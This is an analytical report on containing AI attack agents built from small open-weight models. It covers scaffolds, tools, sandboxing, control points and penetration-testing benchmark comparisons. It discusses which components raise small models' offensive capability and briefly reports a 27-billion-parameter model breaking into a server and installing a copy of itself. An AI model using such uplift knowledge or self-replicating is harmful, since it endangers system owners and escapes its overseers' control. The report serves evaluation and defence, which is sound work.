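# Containing AI agents built from small models and attack tools

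## What these systems are and what it means to contain them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot act on another computer by itself, so developers connect it to other programs. The model writes a request, the software carries it out, and the result returns to the model as text. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many of these steps with little human help. Most agents do ordinary work such as programming or customer service, but some attack computer systems. The lawful version of that work is penetration testing, which *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as an authorised simulated cyberattack on a computer system. The same software can also be used without permission.

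Anyone who has to assess such an agent, limit it, or judge whether it is under control has to consider several parts, often from different makers. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM agents security duality* that the model is only the core of an agent, yet most security research has concentrated on it. The damage an agent can do also depends on its tools and access. A model that seems harmless in conversation may do real damage with a command line and a stolen password, and a far more capable one may do none if its computer has no network connection.

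### The parts

The language model chooses each next step. Its tools determine what it can do beyond writing text. These are programs it can call, such as a scanner, a web browser or a command line. In a tool call, the model writes the program's name and the details the program needs, but it does not run the program itself.

The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that assembles the text the model sees, carries out its tool calls, passes back the results and stores notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts wrote for policymakers, counts tools as part of the scaffolding, while *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) treats the two separately. The narrower definition is more useful for containment, since an operator can remove a tool and leave the scaffold running. A scaffold can be simple. *Cochise* (Happe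 and Cito, 2026) presents one for penetration testing that has 630 lines of code and lets its user swap one model for another.

A scanner probes a range of addresses and lists the machines that answer, the services they offer and sometimes the known flaws in those services. Network administrators used scanners long before language models existed. Code execution is a much more open-ended tool, because the model writes a command or a whole program and a computer runs it. Happe and Cito describe the resulting set of possible actions as unbounded. An assessor therefore learns little about an agent's limits from its tool list if the list includes a command line, because the model can try to write a substitute for any missing tool.

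The scaffold mostly handles the agent's memory. A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the scaffold typically resends the task, the tool calls so far and their results each time. This history must fit into the context window, the largest amount of text that the model can process at once. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, once the history passes a set length, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Cochise also has a separate store for its findings and for the accounts it has taken over.

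Developers also address the same limit by dividing the work among several agents, which are often a single model given different instructions. In Cochise, a planner keeps track of the long-term plan and hands one job at a time to an executor, which issues commands and returns a summary. The scaffold then discards the executor and starts a new one with an empty history for the next job. Discarding the executor does not undo anything it did to the target. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) add an evaluator that scores each proposed action and can block it before it runs.

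These systems are usually modular, so an operator can replace the model, the scaffold, the tools, the computers they run on, or the credentials (the passwords and keys that give the agent access). *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, finds a modular pipeline in 91% of the systems it covers, although only 46% divide the work among several agents. An assessment of one system may no longer hold once its operator replaces a part.

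### One run on a practice website

A capture-the-flag exercise might use a small web shop built with a deliberate flaw and run on an isolated computer. A secret string sits behind the flaw, so anyone who produces the string has shown that the attack worked. Bouchari and colleagues ran their agents against 30 sites of roughly this kind.

The scaffold first writes a prompt for the model. The prompt contains the task, the site's address, a description of two tools (one for commands, one for longer programs), some rules, and two ways to finish (report the string or give up). The agent starts with no other information about the site. The model replies with a short reason and a tool call requesting the front page. The scaffold runs the request, adds the page that the site returns to the end of the text, and sends the full text back to the model. The page contains a login form and a list of orders,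 which the model uses to choose its next call.

Suppose that after several rounds the site returns another customer's record without checking who requested it, and the record contains the string. The model then replies with an answer instead of a tool call, and the loop ends. Successful runs in these experiments took about 11 steps on average, and the scaffold stopped any run that reached 50 steps.

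Bolin describes essentially the same loop for Codex, which is built to write software. Nothing in the loop is specific to attacks. An attacking agent differs from a programming assistant in its task, its tools and the machines it can reach, and sometimes only in its task. A plain coding agent, meaning a general programming agent with no security-specific parts, is therefore a good baseline. The architecture residual is the score of a specialised system minus the score of a plain coding agent that uses the same model. It roughly estimates what the specialised engineering contributes.

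Models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. A test result therefore means little without the number of attempts. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. The two can differ widely. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task has about a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Pass@k is the relevant figure when an attacker can retry unobserved, but pass@1 is a better measure when the network raises an alarm at the first failure.

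In a real intrusion, the attacker usually finds targets, finds a weakness in one of them, gains entry, moves further through the network, and takes data. The practice website covers only the second and third of these five stages. The five stages are enough for most purposes here, though finer divisions exist. The kill chain of the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven stages, and MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023), a widely used catalogue of attack methods, has fourteen categories, one of which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) split in two.

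### Small and open-weight are different properties

A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, the values that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. The memory a model needs depends largely on this number. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes, so they fit on a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes, with room left for the text being processed. "Small model" here means one that runs on a single processor of that class or on less.

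Running a model takes both memory and computation. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), through a method known as mixture of experts. As Raschka explains in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, these models contain many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a router selects a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and their number largely determines how much computation the token requires. Model names often give both the total and active parameter counts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active ones. It needs more memory than Qwen3.6-27B, which uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token, but does only about a ninth as much arithmetic per token.

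The number of active parameters only approximates the compute a model uses per token. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Inkling 2 Mini, a November 2026 model with 26.4 billion total and 3.4 billion active parameters. The model sends each token through its middle layers three times, so its compute per token corresponds to 5.4 billion active parameters.

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. A hosted model is available only through a provider's service, so the provider can see requests and refuse them. Either kind can be small or large. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the news site Forkast gives its download size as about 1.56 terabytes. Holding the parameters alone takes at least twenty processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka,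 2026) lists Meta's Muse Spark Open at 816 billion parameters. All the models in the table below are open-weight, but only the top three are small. The hardware listed for the Qwen models was used in the experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The other two hardware entries follow from the arithmetic above.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | 80 GB processors |
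|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | a fraction of the total | at least 20 |

Model size matters here because much of the official evidence about open-weight models concerns very large ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on short security tasks and in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing complete attacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the leading open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. That 4–7 month figure is based on GLM-5.2, which is too large for any single processor to hold, and DeepSeek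 V4-Pro. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts DeepSeek-V4 at slightly more than half the size of Kimi K3, which means DeepSeek-V4 has well over a trillion parameters. A joint British and American assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) examined Kimi K3 itself. None of this shows how far a 27-billion-parameter model is behind the best closed models. The rest of this report therefore gives model sizes, so that readers don't mistake a result for a trillion-parameter model for one about small models.

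Small models still deserve separate attention. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that malware which calls a hosted model is easy to disrupt, because the provider can suspend the account, and judged current models too large to travel inside the malware. That judgement is already out of date. By May, Air and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter model, running on one processor, that could break into a test server and install a working copy of itself there.

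### Confining one's own agent and limiting other people's

People use "containing AI" to mean either confining an agent that an organisation runs on its own network or limiting a system that a stranger runs. In the first case, the organisation chooses the model and the tools, owns or rents the computers, holds the credentials, and can shut the agent down. The second is much harder because the people who want to stop the system may not know it exists, and none of them controls all its parts.

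Containment in the strict sense and access control both serve these jobs. Containment limits what a running system can reach, while access control limits who can obtain a part of the system or what that part may do. A provider that checks a customer's identity before offering a model is using access control, as is a company that gives its agent an account that can read a database but not change it. Containment fails when a running agent gets around a barrier, while access control fails when the wrong person obtains a part or the right person passes it on.

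AI agents are usually contained in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Egress control adds rules about which outside addresses the program may contact. The sandbox that Bolin describes for Codex covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Happe and Cito isolate their agent more thoroughly, keeping its code and logs on one machine and running its commands on another inside a test network that can remain cut off from the internet. The agent cannot rewrite its own records, and a target it has compromised offers no easy route back to the machine that holds the agent's code.

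Every authorised test also has a scope, which lists the systems it may touch and the actions it may take. Something outside the model has to enforce the scope, because the model can disregard instructions in its prompt. Bouchari and colleagues, for example, relied on the prompt to tell their agents not to browse the host computer's files. The scaffold is one place to enforce such a limit because every tool call passes through it, and Happe and Cito regard it as the natural place to log and gate what an agent does. But a check in the scaffold can examine only the request. If the request is to run a program, the sandbox determines what that program can reach.

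Containing a stranger's system depends on control points, which are parts that an identifiable party can inspect, restrict or withdraw. A hosted model is a control point because its provider can watch for misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model stops being a control point once it is released. According to AISI, the powers its developer permanently loses include monitoring use, banning users and withdrawing the model. Download sites can still remove a model, which hinders many casual users according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but copies survive elsewhere. Owners can also alter their copies. In *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, Raschka (2026) mentions an add-on of extra parameters that tunes Qwen3.6-27B for coding agents and tool use. The add-on is legitimate, but the same freedom to alter a model lets someone train it not to refuse requests.

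A company can run an open-weight model in a sealed network and confine it as tightly as any other program, so openness matters far less to someone confining their own agent than to someone worried about other people's. Size also matters more when the agent is someone else's. Running Kimi K3 requires owning or renting about twenty data-centre processors, and the companies that rent out such clusters are a control point. A 27-billion-parameter model needs only one processor, which a great many people can supply.

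The two jobs also call for different standards of success. An agent's operator can list everything the agent should be able to reach, then test whether it can reach anything else. Nobody can do that for systems whose number and location are unknown. For those systems, the best available evidence is indirect: whether attackers find the parts harder to get, whether attempts fail more often, and whether successful attempts do less damage. Some of this depends on the target's owner, who cannot reach the attacker's machine but can limit how far an intruder gets.

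## Identify what each tool adds to a small model

A small model usually knows less than a large one, loses track of a long task sooner and makes more mistakes. *Building Adaptative and Transparent Cyber Agents with Local Language Models* (Rigaki, Catania and Garcia, 2025) lists short context windows and a greater tendency to produce false information among the limitations of small models. The other parts of an agent can make up for some of these weaknesses. Scanners reduce how much the model has to examine, and code execution shows whether a guess was right. Retrieval supplies facts the model lacks, while memory and division of labour help when a task is too long for the context window. However, much of the evidence about individual parts comes from larger models, and many of the scores count sub-tasks rather than complete attacks.

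### A small model with very little help

In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026), of the security company TrustedSec, tested what such models can do with few tools. Six self-hosted models of 24 to about 87 billion parameters attacked Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice website. They had one tool for sending web requests and another for re-encoding text. The scaffold had no note-taking or context-window management. Each model attempted each of eight short tasks 100 times. The models' pass rates ranged from 85.4% to 98.5%, and the largest model ranked fourth.

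McGrath had expected 60–70%. The scores probably overstate the models' ability, because all the models knew about Juice Shop from their training. The scoring also checked the website's response and not the method. On one task, nearly all the passes came from a shortcut that avoided the intended attack.

Qwen3.5 27B passed 97.5% of the short tasks but failed all 256 attempts at extracting data from the site's database, a longer task with many steps that depend on earlier ones. McGrath suspects it failed because the scaffold had no memory. Some other failures were unrelated to the models. In one discarded task, the models wrote a correct attack, but the request tool could not send it in the form the site required. An assessor who sees a score of zero should therefore check whether the agent had the tools it needed, since its operator could add a missing one in an afternoon.

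McGrath also dropped three models, of 3, 14 and 20 billion parameters, because they could not call tools reliably. A tool adds nothing to a model that cannot call it, unless the scaffold decides when to use the tool.

### Narrowing the search

Ordinary tools such as network scanners can collect information about a target by a fixed procedure, without a model. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the first of six stages in an attack on a website and does not score it. In the study, GPT-4o, a hosted model from OpenAI, worked through the other five stages in order on 12 practice targets. It completed the attack in 31% of runs, even though it started with correct information about each target.

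Replacing the model's output at successive stages with answers from human experts showed where the attacks went wrong. A correct list of possible weaknesses made the biggest difference, raising the success rate by 19 percentage points to 50%. Removing the weaknesses that did not apply to the target raised it to 53%, and choosing the next one to attack raised it to 67%. These gains are upper limits for a real scanner, which would miss some weaknesses and report others that are not there. They also come from GPT-4o, which nobody can run on a single processor of their own. Still, if GPT-4o benefits this much from a narrower search, a weaker model should need one at least as much.

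Finding flaws in source code poses a similar problem, and here small models have been tested. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations, had found serious old flaws in widely used software. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether cheaper models could recognise two of them. Fort is the chief scientist of AISLE, a company that builds AI systems to find and repair software flaws.

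For the first test, Fort cut the faulty function out of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, and explained where its input came from. Eight models then each assessed the function in a single request, without tools, and all of them found the flaw. They included GPT-OSS-20b, which has 20 billion parameters (3.6 billion active), and the much larger DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion.

The second flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was harder to see because it depended on what happens when a number passes its maximum and wraps around. Only GPT-OSS-120b identified the full flaw. It has about 120 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active. At four bits per parameter it takes up roughly 60 gigabytes, so it still fits on one large processor. Kimi K2, another open-weight model, found part of the problem. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code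 robust.

The obvious objection is that isolating the function gave away much of the answer. FreeBSD's core has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, and the models received almost none of it. Some of the questions also hinted at the kind of error to look for. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve if they had to search the code themselves, but argues that a good scaffold would isolate the right code anyway. AISLE has a commercial interest in Fort's conclusion that the system matters more than the model, because it sells its skill in building such systems.

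The company responded by building a simple scaffold and trying it. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that sends every file in a codebase through the same three steps. A model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws in a second request, and challenges each finding in further requests with the help of a text search across the codebase. The scanner never runs the code it examines. Its default model is GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest hosted model at the time. The model could not reliably produce output in the requested format, so much of the scanner's 1,700 lines of code interprets its output.

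The scanner covered the FreeBSD core in ten hours. The whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD and all the comparisons between models, cost less than $100 in model fees. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE then examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones by hand, with help from coding assistants, and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed at least one by the time the article appeared.

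This answers much of the objection, because nobody told the scanner where to look. It does not show that a small model can do the whole job, since people and other AI tools did the final sorting. The scanner also reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and Fort reports no test of it on the OpenBSD flaw. Examining everything cheaply seems to work best for flaws that are easy to recognise once a model looks in the right place.

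### Checking guesses

A model told to look for flaws tends to report them whether or not they exist. After the first article appeared, a reader noticed that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then gave the repaired function to seven models, and they raised false alarms in 13 of 19 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three of its runs.

False alarms matter so much because real flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a real flaw. A model flags all 10 but also flags 30% of the other 9,990, so only 10 of its 3,007 reports are real. A tool that tests each report, keeps all the real ones and lets through 1% of the false ones would cut the false reports from 2,997 to about 30.

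| | Real flaws reported | False reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 | 2,997 | 0.3% |
| Model and validating tool | 10 | about 30 | 25% |

A reviewer who needs an hour per report would have about 3,000 hours of work with the model alone and 40 with the validating tool. A better model would help much less than the tool. If its false-alarm rate were 10% instead of 30%, it would still produce 999 false reports, and only 1% of the total would be real. These numbers are invented, and a real validating tool would also discard some real flaws. If it discarded three of the 10 real flaws, the share of real reports would fall to about 19%, still far higher than with the model alone.

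AISLE's scanner validates by sending more requests to a model. Fort tested three open-weight models on the FreeBSD flaw both with and without the scanner, three times each, so their answers can be compared.

| Model | Total parameters (active) | Found flaw, function alone | Accepted repair, function alone | Found flaw, scanner | Accepted repair, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 billion (3.6 billion) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
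| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion (all) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 120 billion (5.1 billion) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the scanner, GPT-OSS-20b stopped raising false alarms but missed one detection. Qwen3-32B missed the flaw more often and raised as many false alarms as before, while GPT-OSS-120b had no room to improve. These results come from only three runs per cell. The input also differed, because the scanner had to find the flaw in a complete file of 1,653 lines, so the changes cannot be attributed entirely to the extra review.

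Running the code is a stronger check than querying a model again, because the result does not depend on a model's output. Developers can run a program under a tool that reports any attempt to write outside the memory set aside for it. The resulting error can be recorded, and it distinguishes a real memory flaw from a false report. Fort notes that Anthropic's scaffold for Mythos used this kind of check.

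Running code also lets a model correct its mistakes. In tests by Yang and colleagues, nine models wrote attack programs, of which about 69% ran without syntax errors but only 26% had the intended effect. The researchers then returned the error messages from 36 broken programs and allowed up to five revisions. The models repaired about 60% of them, their best result at any stage. GPT-OSS-120b had one of the lowest scores for writing working attacks (14%) but the highest for repairing broken ones (81%). However, "repaired" only means that the program ran, and error messages show syntax mistakes much better than they show that the attack itself was the wrong approach.

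An attacker with a copy of the target's software can test guesses in private and discard the bad ones. Without a copy, the attacker has to test them on the target itself, where the owner has a chance to notice each failure.

### Supplying knowledge

Sometimes a model fails because it doesn't know a particular technique. One of McGrath's tasks depended on an obscure way around a file restriction. Three of the models passed it in 99–100% of attempts, while Qwen3 32B passed in 58% and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder in 37%. McGrath concluded that a model had to know the technique already, because trial and error would not lead to it.

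Retrieval can fill such gaps without changing the model. The scaffold searches a collection of documents for passages related to the current step and adds the best matches to the prompt. In *xOffense*, Phung, Le and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval with Qwen3-32B on six practice machines. They had first fine-tuned the model by training it further on examples of penetration testing, and they ran it on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. With retrieval, the fine-tuned model completed every sub-task on two machines and gained 20 and 16 percentage points on two others. The original model gained much less. With the same documents, it completed only 25% of the sub-tasks on one of the machines where the fine-tuned model completed them all.

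These are sub-task scores from the best of five runs on each machine, so they show the system's best performance. They may also overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar target, because the model may have been trained on solutions to some of the test machines. All six machines came from VulnHub, a public collection of practice machines, and the training examples included solutions from that collection.

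The same paper's main results come from a different set of 33 tasks. The fine-tuned model completed 24 of them (73%), and the original completed 10 (30%). On sub-tasks, the fine-tuned model scored 79% at pass@5, which is the paper's headline figure, and 61% at pass@1. The original scored 52% and 23%, so fine-tuning made the system more consistent as well as more capable. Phung and colleagues acknowledge that quirks of their training data may explain part of the improvement.

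Retrieval also brings in material that doesn't help. In PentestEval, models wrote their own web searches for weaknesses that might affect a target. On average they found 45% of the weaknesses on the experts' list, but they also returned so many irrelevant ones that only 29% of the items on either list appeared on both. For GPT-OSS-120b, the figures were 28% and 11%. A model that retrieves this badly needs another component to filter the results, and filtering is also error-prone. Yang and colleagues traced about half of the filtering mistakes to version numbers. Models misread version ranges written in mathematical symbols but understood the same ranges in plain words, which a scaffold could easily provide.

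Some models may not need retrieval. The survey *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) describes an experiment in which Happe and colleagues had agents attack a realistic company network. They found that modern models already had enough knowledge to do this without retrieved documents, although results varied from run to run. That finding is about modern models in general, and McGrath's results suggest it holds for some small models but not others. Anyone hoping to weaken an agent by cutting off its reference material should first test how much knowledge its model already has.

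### Keeping track of a long task

The output of scanners and other attack tools can easily overflow a small model's context window, which in xOffense is 16,384 tokens. When a tool returns more than 8,000 characters, a memory component reads the output in pieces and keeps only what seems important. Separate agents handle reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, and each passes a summary to the next. None of the paper's five test scenarios removes the memory or the division into agents, so the tests don't show how much either contributes to the result.

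Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tested five such functions by adding them one at a time to three multi-module agents. All three agents ran on GPT-4, so the results show which functions help an agent but not how much they would help a small model. The table gives the share of sub-tasks each agent completed on practice machines, and the percentage points that each function added.

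| | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Memory shared across all stages | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Structured messages between modules | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| A check that blocks needless or repeated actions | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Replanning after a failure | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Monitoring of live network events | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

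Replanning was the most helpful addition for two of the three agents. Shared memory did little for PenHeal, which already kept track of its earlier work fairly well. Monitoring helped all three agents equally because it enabled one kind of task they had all failed before, intercepting live traffic.

The paper also gives a maximum of 100% for each agent, which is exactly the original score plus the five gains. This is suspicious because the functions overlap. For example, shared memory and messages between modules both prevent an agent from losing information, and an agent can only recover the same information once. The 100% is best read as a sum rather than a test result.

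GPT-4 completed 72.7% of the sub-tasks without any of these modules. None of the three agents matched that score, even with its most helpful function added. Information can get lost when work is divided among agents, and the added functions partly made up for that loss. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o: two systems of cooperating agents completed 3% and 6% of attacks, compared with 31% for the fixed sequence of stages. Having more agents therefore doesn't necessarily make a system more dangerous. Dividing the work may help a small model more, because it runs out of context sooner, but these experiments don't test that.

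A planner can still help if it gives the model a clear aim. Yang and colleagues asked models to rank a target's weaknesses in the order an attacker should try them, and compared the rankings with those of experts. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the models averaged 0.25. When the researchers told the models what the next step was meant to achieve, the average rose to 0.50, and GPT-OSS-120b went from 0.26 to 0.57. Telling GPT-OSS-120b to reason step by step made no difference. The researchers supplied correct aims, but a planner in a working agent would sometimes choose the wrong one.

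With enough support, quite small models can carry an attack through several stages. In *Let it hack* (2026), from the University of Portsmouth, Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters scanned a standard test system, analysed its weaknesses and exploited several of them without human help after the start. This result does not show how often such attacks succeed.

Rigaki and colleagues used an even smaller model, fine-tuned and with 7 billion parameters, in Hackphyr, an agent that attacks a simulated network. Hackphyr won more than 85% of the simpler scenarios, which had no defenders, and 23–50% of the more complex ones. They report that it came close to the best commercial models they tested. A simulation can show that a model this small chooses sensible next steps, from exploring the network to taking data. It is much weaker evidence that the model could operate real tools and interpret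 their output, which McGrath's smallest models failed to do.

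## Measure how much comes from the model and how much from the scaffold

Anyone who wants to limit attacking agents needs to know how much of their skill comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Restricting access to strong models limits what attackers can do if most of the skill comes from the model, but it achieves less if most comes from the scaffold, because an attacker can put a weaker model into a well-built scaffold. Scaffolds are ordinary software that anyone can copy. AISLE argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. Headline scores rarely separate the two effects, because developers often run a new attack system on a newer model than earlier systems used.

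### What a fair test requires

Two systems being compared have to use the same model, or nobody can tell whether a gain came from the model or the scaffold. They also need the same budget. *AgentXploit* (2026) presents a specialised system that attacks AI agents. The system succeeded on 59.3% of tasks, while Codex succeeded on 38.4%. When Codex had the same limit on tokens per task, the gap shrank from about 21 percentage points to 13.

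An agent can also stop with much of its budget unused. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), agents that had stopped got further in exploiting software flaws when told to continue. A tester should therefore apply the same stopping rule to both systems.

Before every run, the tester should plant a new random flag (the secret string that proves success) in each target, so that a model cannot score by repeating a flag from its training data. The tester should also run each system several times, because with only one run of each it is easy to mistake chance for good engineering. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three general coding scaffolds and then repeated the runs unchanged. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome on about as many tasks as running the same scaffold again.

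The last requirement is a plain coding agent as the baseline. The architecture residual is the specialised system's score minus the plain agent's average pass@1 score. A weak baseline inflates the residual, so the tester should try several plain agents and use the best one.

### A plain coding agent on 104 websites

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) nearly followed this procedure in *Baselines Before Architecture*. They used the XBOW benchmark, a public set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications covering 26 categories of weakness. Bouchari and colleagues took their 30 practice sites from the same set.

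They began by running three general coding agents through the whole benchmark twice, all using OpenAI's GPT-5 with a limit of $0.75 per task. Codex solved 70 tasks in each pass, OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46. A specialised system's residual depends heavily on which of these agents is the baseline. MAPTA, whose agents divide the work into coordinating, attacking and validating, had a published score of 76.9% with GPT-5. Its residual is 26.9 points against Pi but only 9.6 against Codex.

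The other specialised system was PentestGPT V2, which adds 38 purpose-built tools, a memory and a search through possible lines of attack. Its published score with GPT-5.2 was 85.0%.

| Specialised system | Model | Published score | Plain Codex, average pass@1 | Residual | Plain Codex, pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

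Both residuals are positive, so the specialised engineering seems to help on a single attempt. The last column shows that an attacker who can try twice does at least as well with a plain agent. But the second attempt adds cost. MAPTA reported an average of $0.21 per task, compared with $0.27 for a single attempt by Codex.

The repeated passes also show roughly how much scores vary by chance. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each pass, but only 59 were the same, so 22 tasks changed result. If MAPTA varies about as much, chance alone would typically put its score about four tasks away from the Codex average. MAPTA's lead of ten tasks is therefore probably a real difference, but PentestGPT V2's lead of about five may be due to chance.

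Dhakal and colleagues then kept Codex unchanged and gave it newer models. Codex's average rose 25 points, from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. They also raised the spending limit with each model, to $5 per task for GPT-5.5. The higher limits explain only part of the gain, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each, while GPT-5 solved 81 in its two passes combined.

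On these figures, a specialised scaffold added slightly less than one model upgrade. MAPTA with GPT-5 scored 76.9%, and plain Codex with GPT-5.2 scored 79.8%. An attacker stuck with the older model could make up most of the difference through engineering or retries. However, a plain agent already scores 92.3% on XBOW, so no scaffold can add more than 7.7 points to that score. A small gain from scaffolding on XBOW would therefore not show that scaffolds have stopped mattering on harder targets.

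Writing security advice into the prompt did not help. Detailed instructions reduced Codex's score with GPT-5 from 70 tasks per pass to 64 and 58. A version that replaced the whole system prompt scored 60 and 68. Both cost more to run than the default.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not rerun MAPTA or PentestGPT V2. They compared their results with published scores from other laboratories, which had used different budgets. They also had to repair about 40 of the targets, so their version of the benchmark differed from the others. Two passes are too few to measure how reliably an agent solves a given task. Codex comes from the same company as the models, which may have made it an unusually strong baseline.

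Bouchari and colleagues built and ran all their own designs, so they didn't have to rely on borrowed scores. Their simplest agent solved 9 of 30 tasks with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5, counting a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded. Adding an evaluator and a planner to the GPT-5 agent left the total at 19 but made the agent more consistent, raising the number of successful runs from 45 to 53 out of 90. It also cut the average cost per task from $0.90 to $0.59. Single-attempt success therefore rose by about nine points, close to MAPTA's residual.

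Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, also solved 19 tasks. It used a different model and had only one run per task, so its result is weak evidence about the scaffold alone. None of these systems had a browser, so they all failed the tasks that required one to run a malicious script, and better planning could not have helped.

### One model in several scaffolds

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only the scaffold. They used alias2-mini, which they describe as mid-capability. It can run entirely on a customer's own computers, but that does not make it small in the sense used here. They tested the scaffolds on 33 exercises from Cybench, a public collection from past hacking competitions. Scaffolds built on Claude Code and Codex solved 15 each, two others solved 10 each, and the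 weakest solved 7. Four of the scaffolds running in parallel and sharing their findings solved 19.

The range of 7 to 15 with one model is weaker evidence for the scaffold's effect than it looks, because the scaffolds had unequal budgets and only one run per task. The weakest scaffold, CAI, stops after $10 or 100 turns. It issued 386 commands in the whole test, while the Claude Code scaffold issued 8,370.

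The result for shared findings is weaker still. Running four scaffolds means making four attempts, so the fair comparison is with the same four running side by side without sharing, which solved 17 tasks. Five tasks were newly solved in the sharing run. CAI solved three of them without ever reading the shared file, so the other agents' notes cannot explain those three.

Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells alias2-mini and has a commercial interest in showing that good engineering can improve the performance of a mid-capability model. An appendix gives higher scores than the main results (for example, 18 tasks instead of 15 for the Claude Code scaffold), so the exact counts are uncertain.

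David and Gervais, who also developed MAPTA, varied both the model and the scaffold in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026). They tested five ways of organising agents with three models on 20 targets, with and without access to the source code, in 600 runs. The share of runs in which agents found and confirmed the weakness ranged from 36.7% to 64.2% across the five designs, but only from 47.5% to 52.0% across the three models.

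The winning design ran three independent copies of one agent and kept the best result. This is close to giving a single agent three attempts, and it cost about two and a half times as much per confirmed weakness. A single agent scored 50.8%, and none of the three designs in which agents coordinated beat that by more than a percentage point. The design with a central planner came last because it tested only the planner's first guess. The targets were only 15 to 44 lines of code, so the ranking may not hold for real software.

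The four comparisons seem to disagree about which part matters more.

| Comparison | Same model, different scaffold | Same scaffold, different model |
|---|---|---|
| Dhakal and colleagues | 5.2 and 9.6 points | 25 points |
| Bouchari and colleagues | about 9 points on one attempt, 0 over three | 33 points over three attempts |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | 24 points, with unequal budgets | not tested |
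| David and Gervais | 27.5 points, including a design with three attempts | 4.5 points |

Much of the disagreement comes from which models each team compared. Dhakal and colleagues used successive models from one company, so the model made a large difference. David and Gervais used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, which performed about equally well on their targets, so the choice of model made very little difference. Neither result gives a fixed share of capability that comes from the model or the scaffold.

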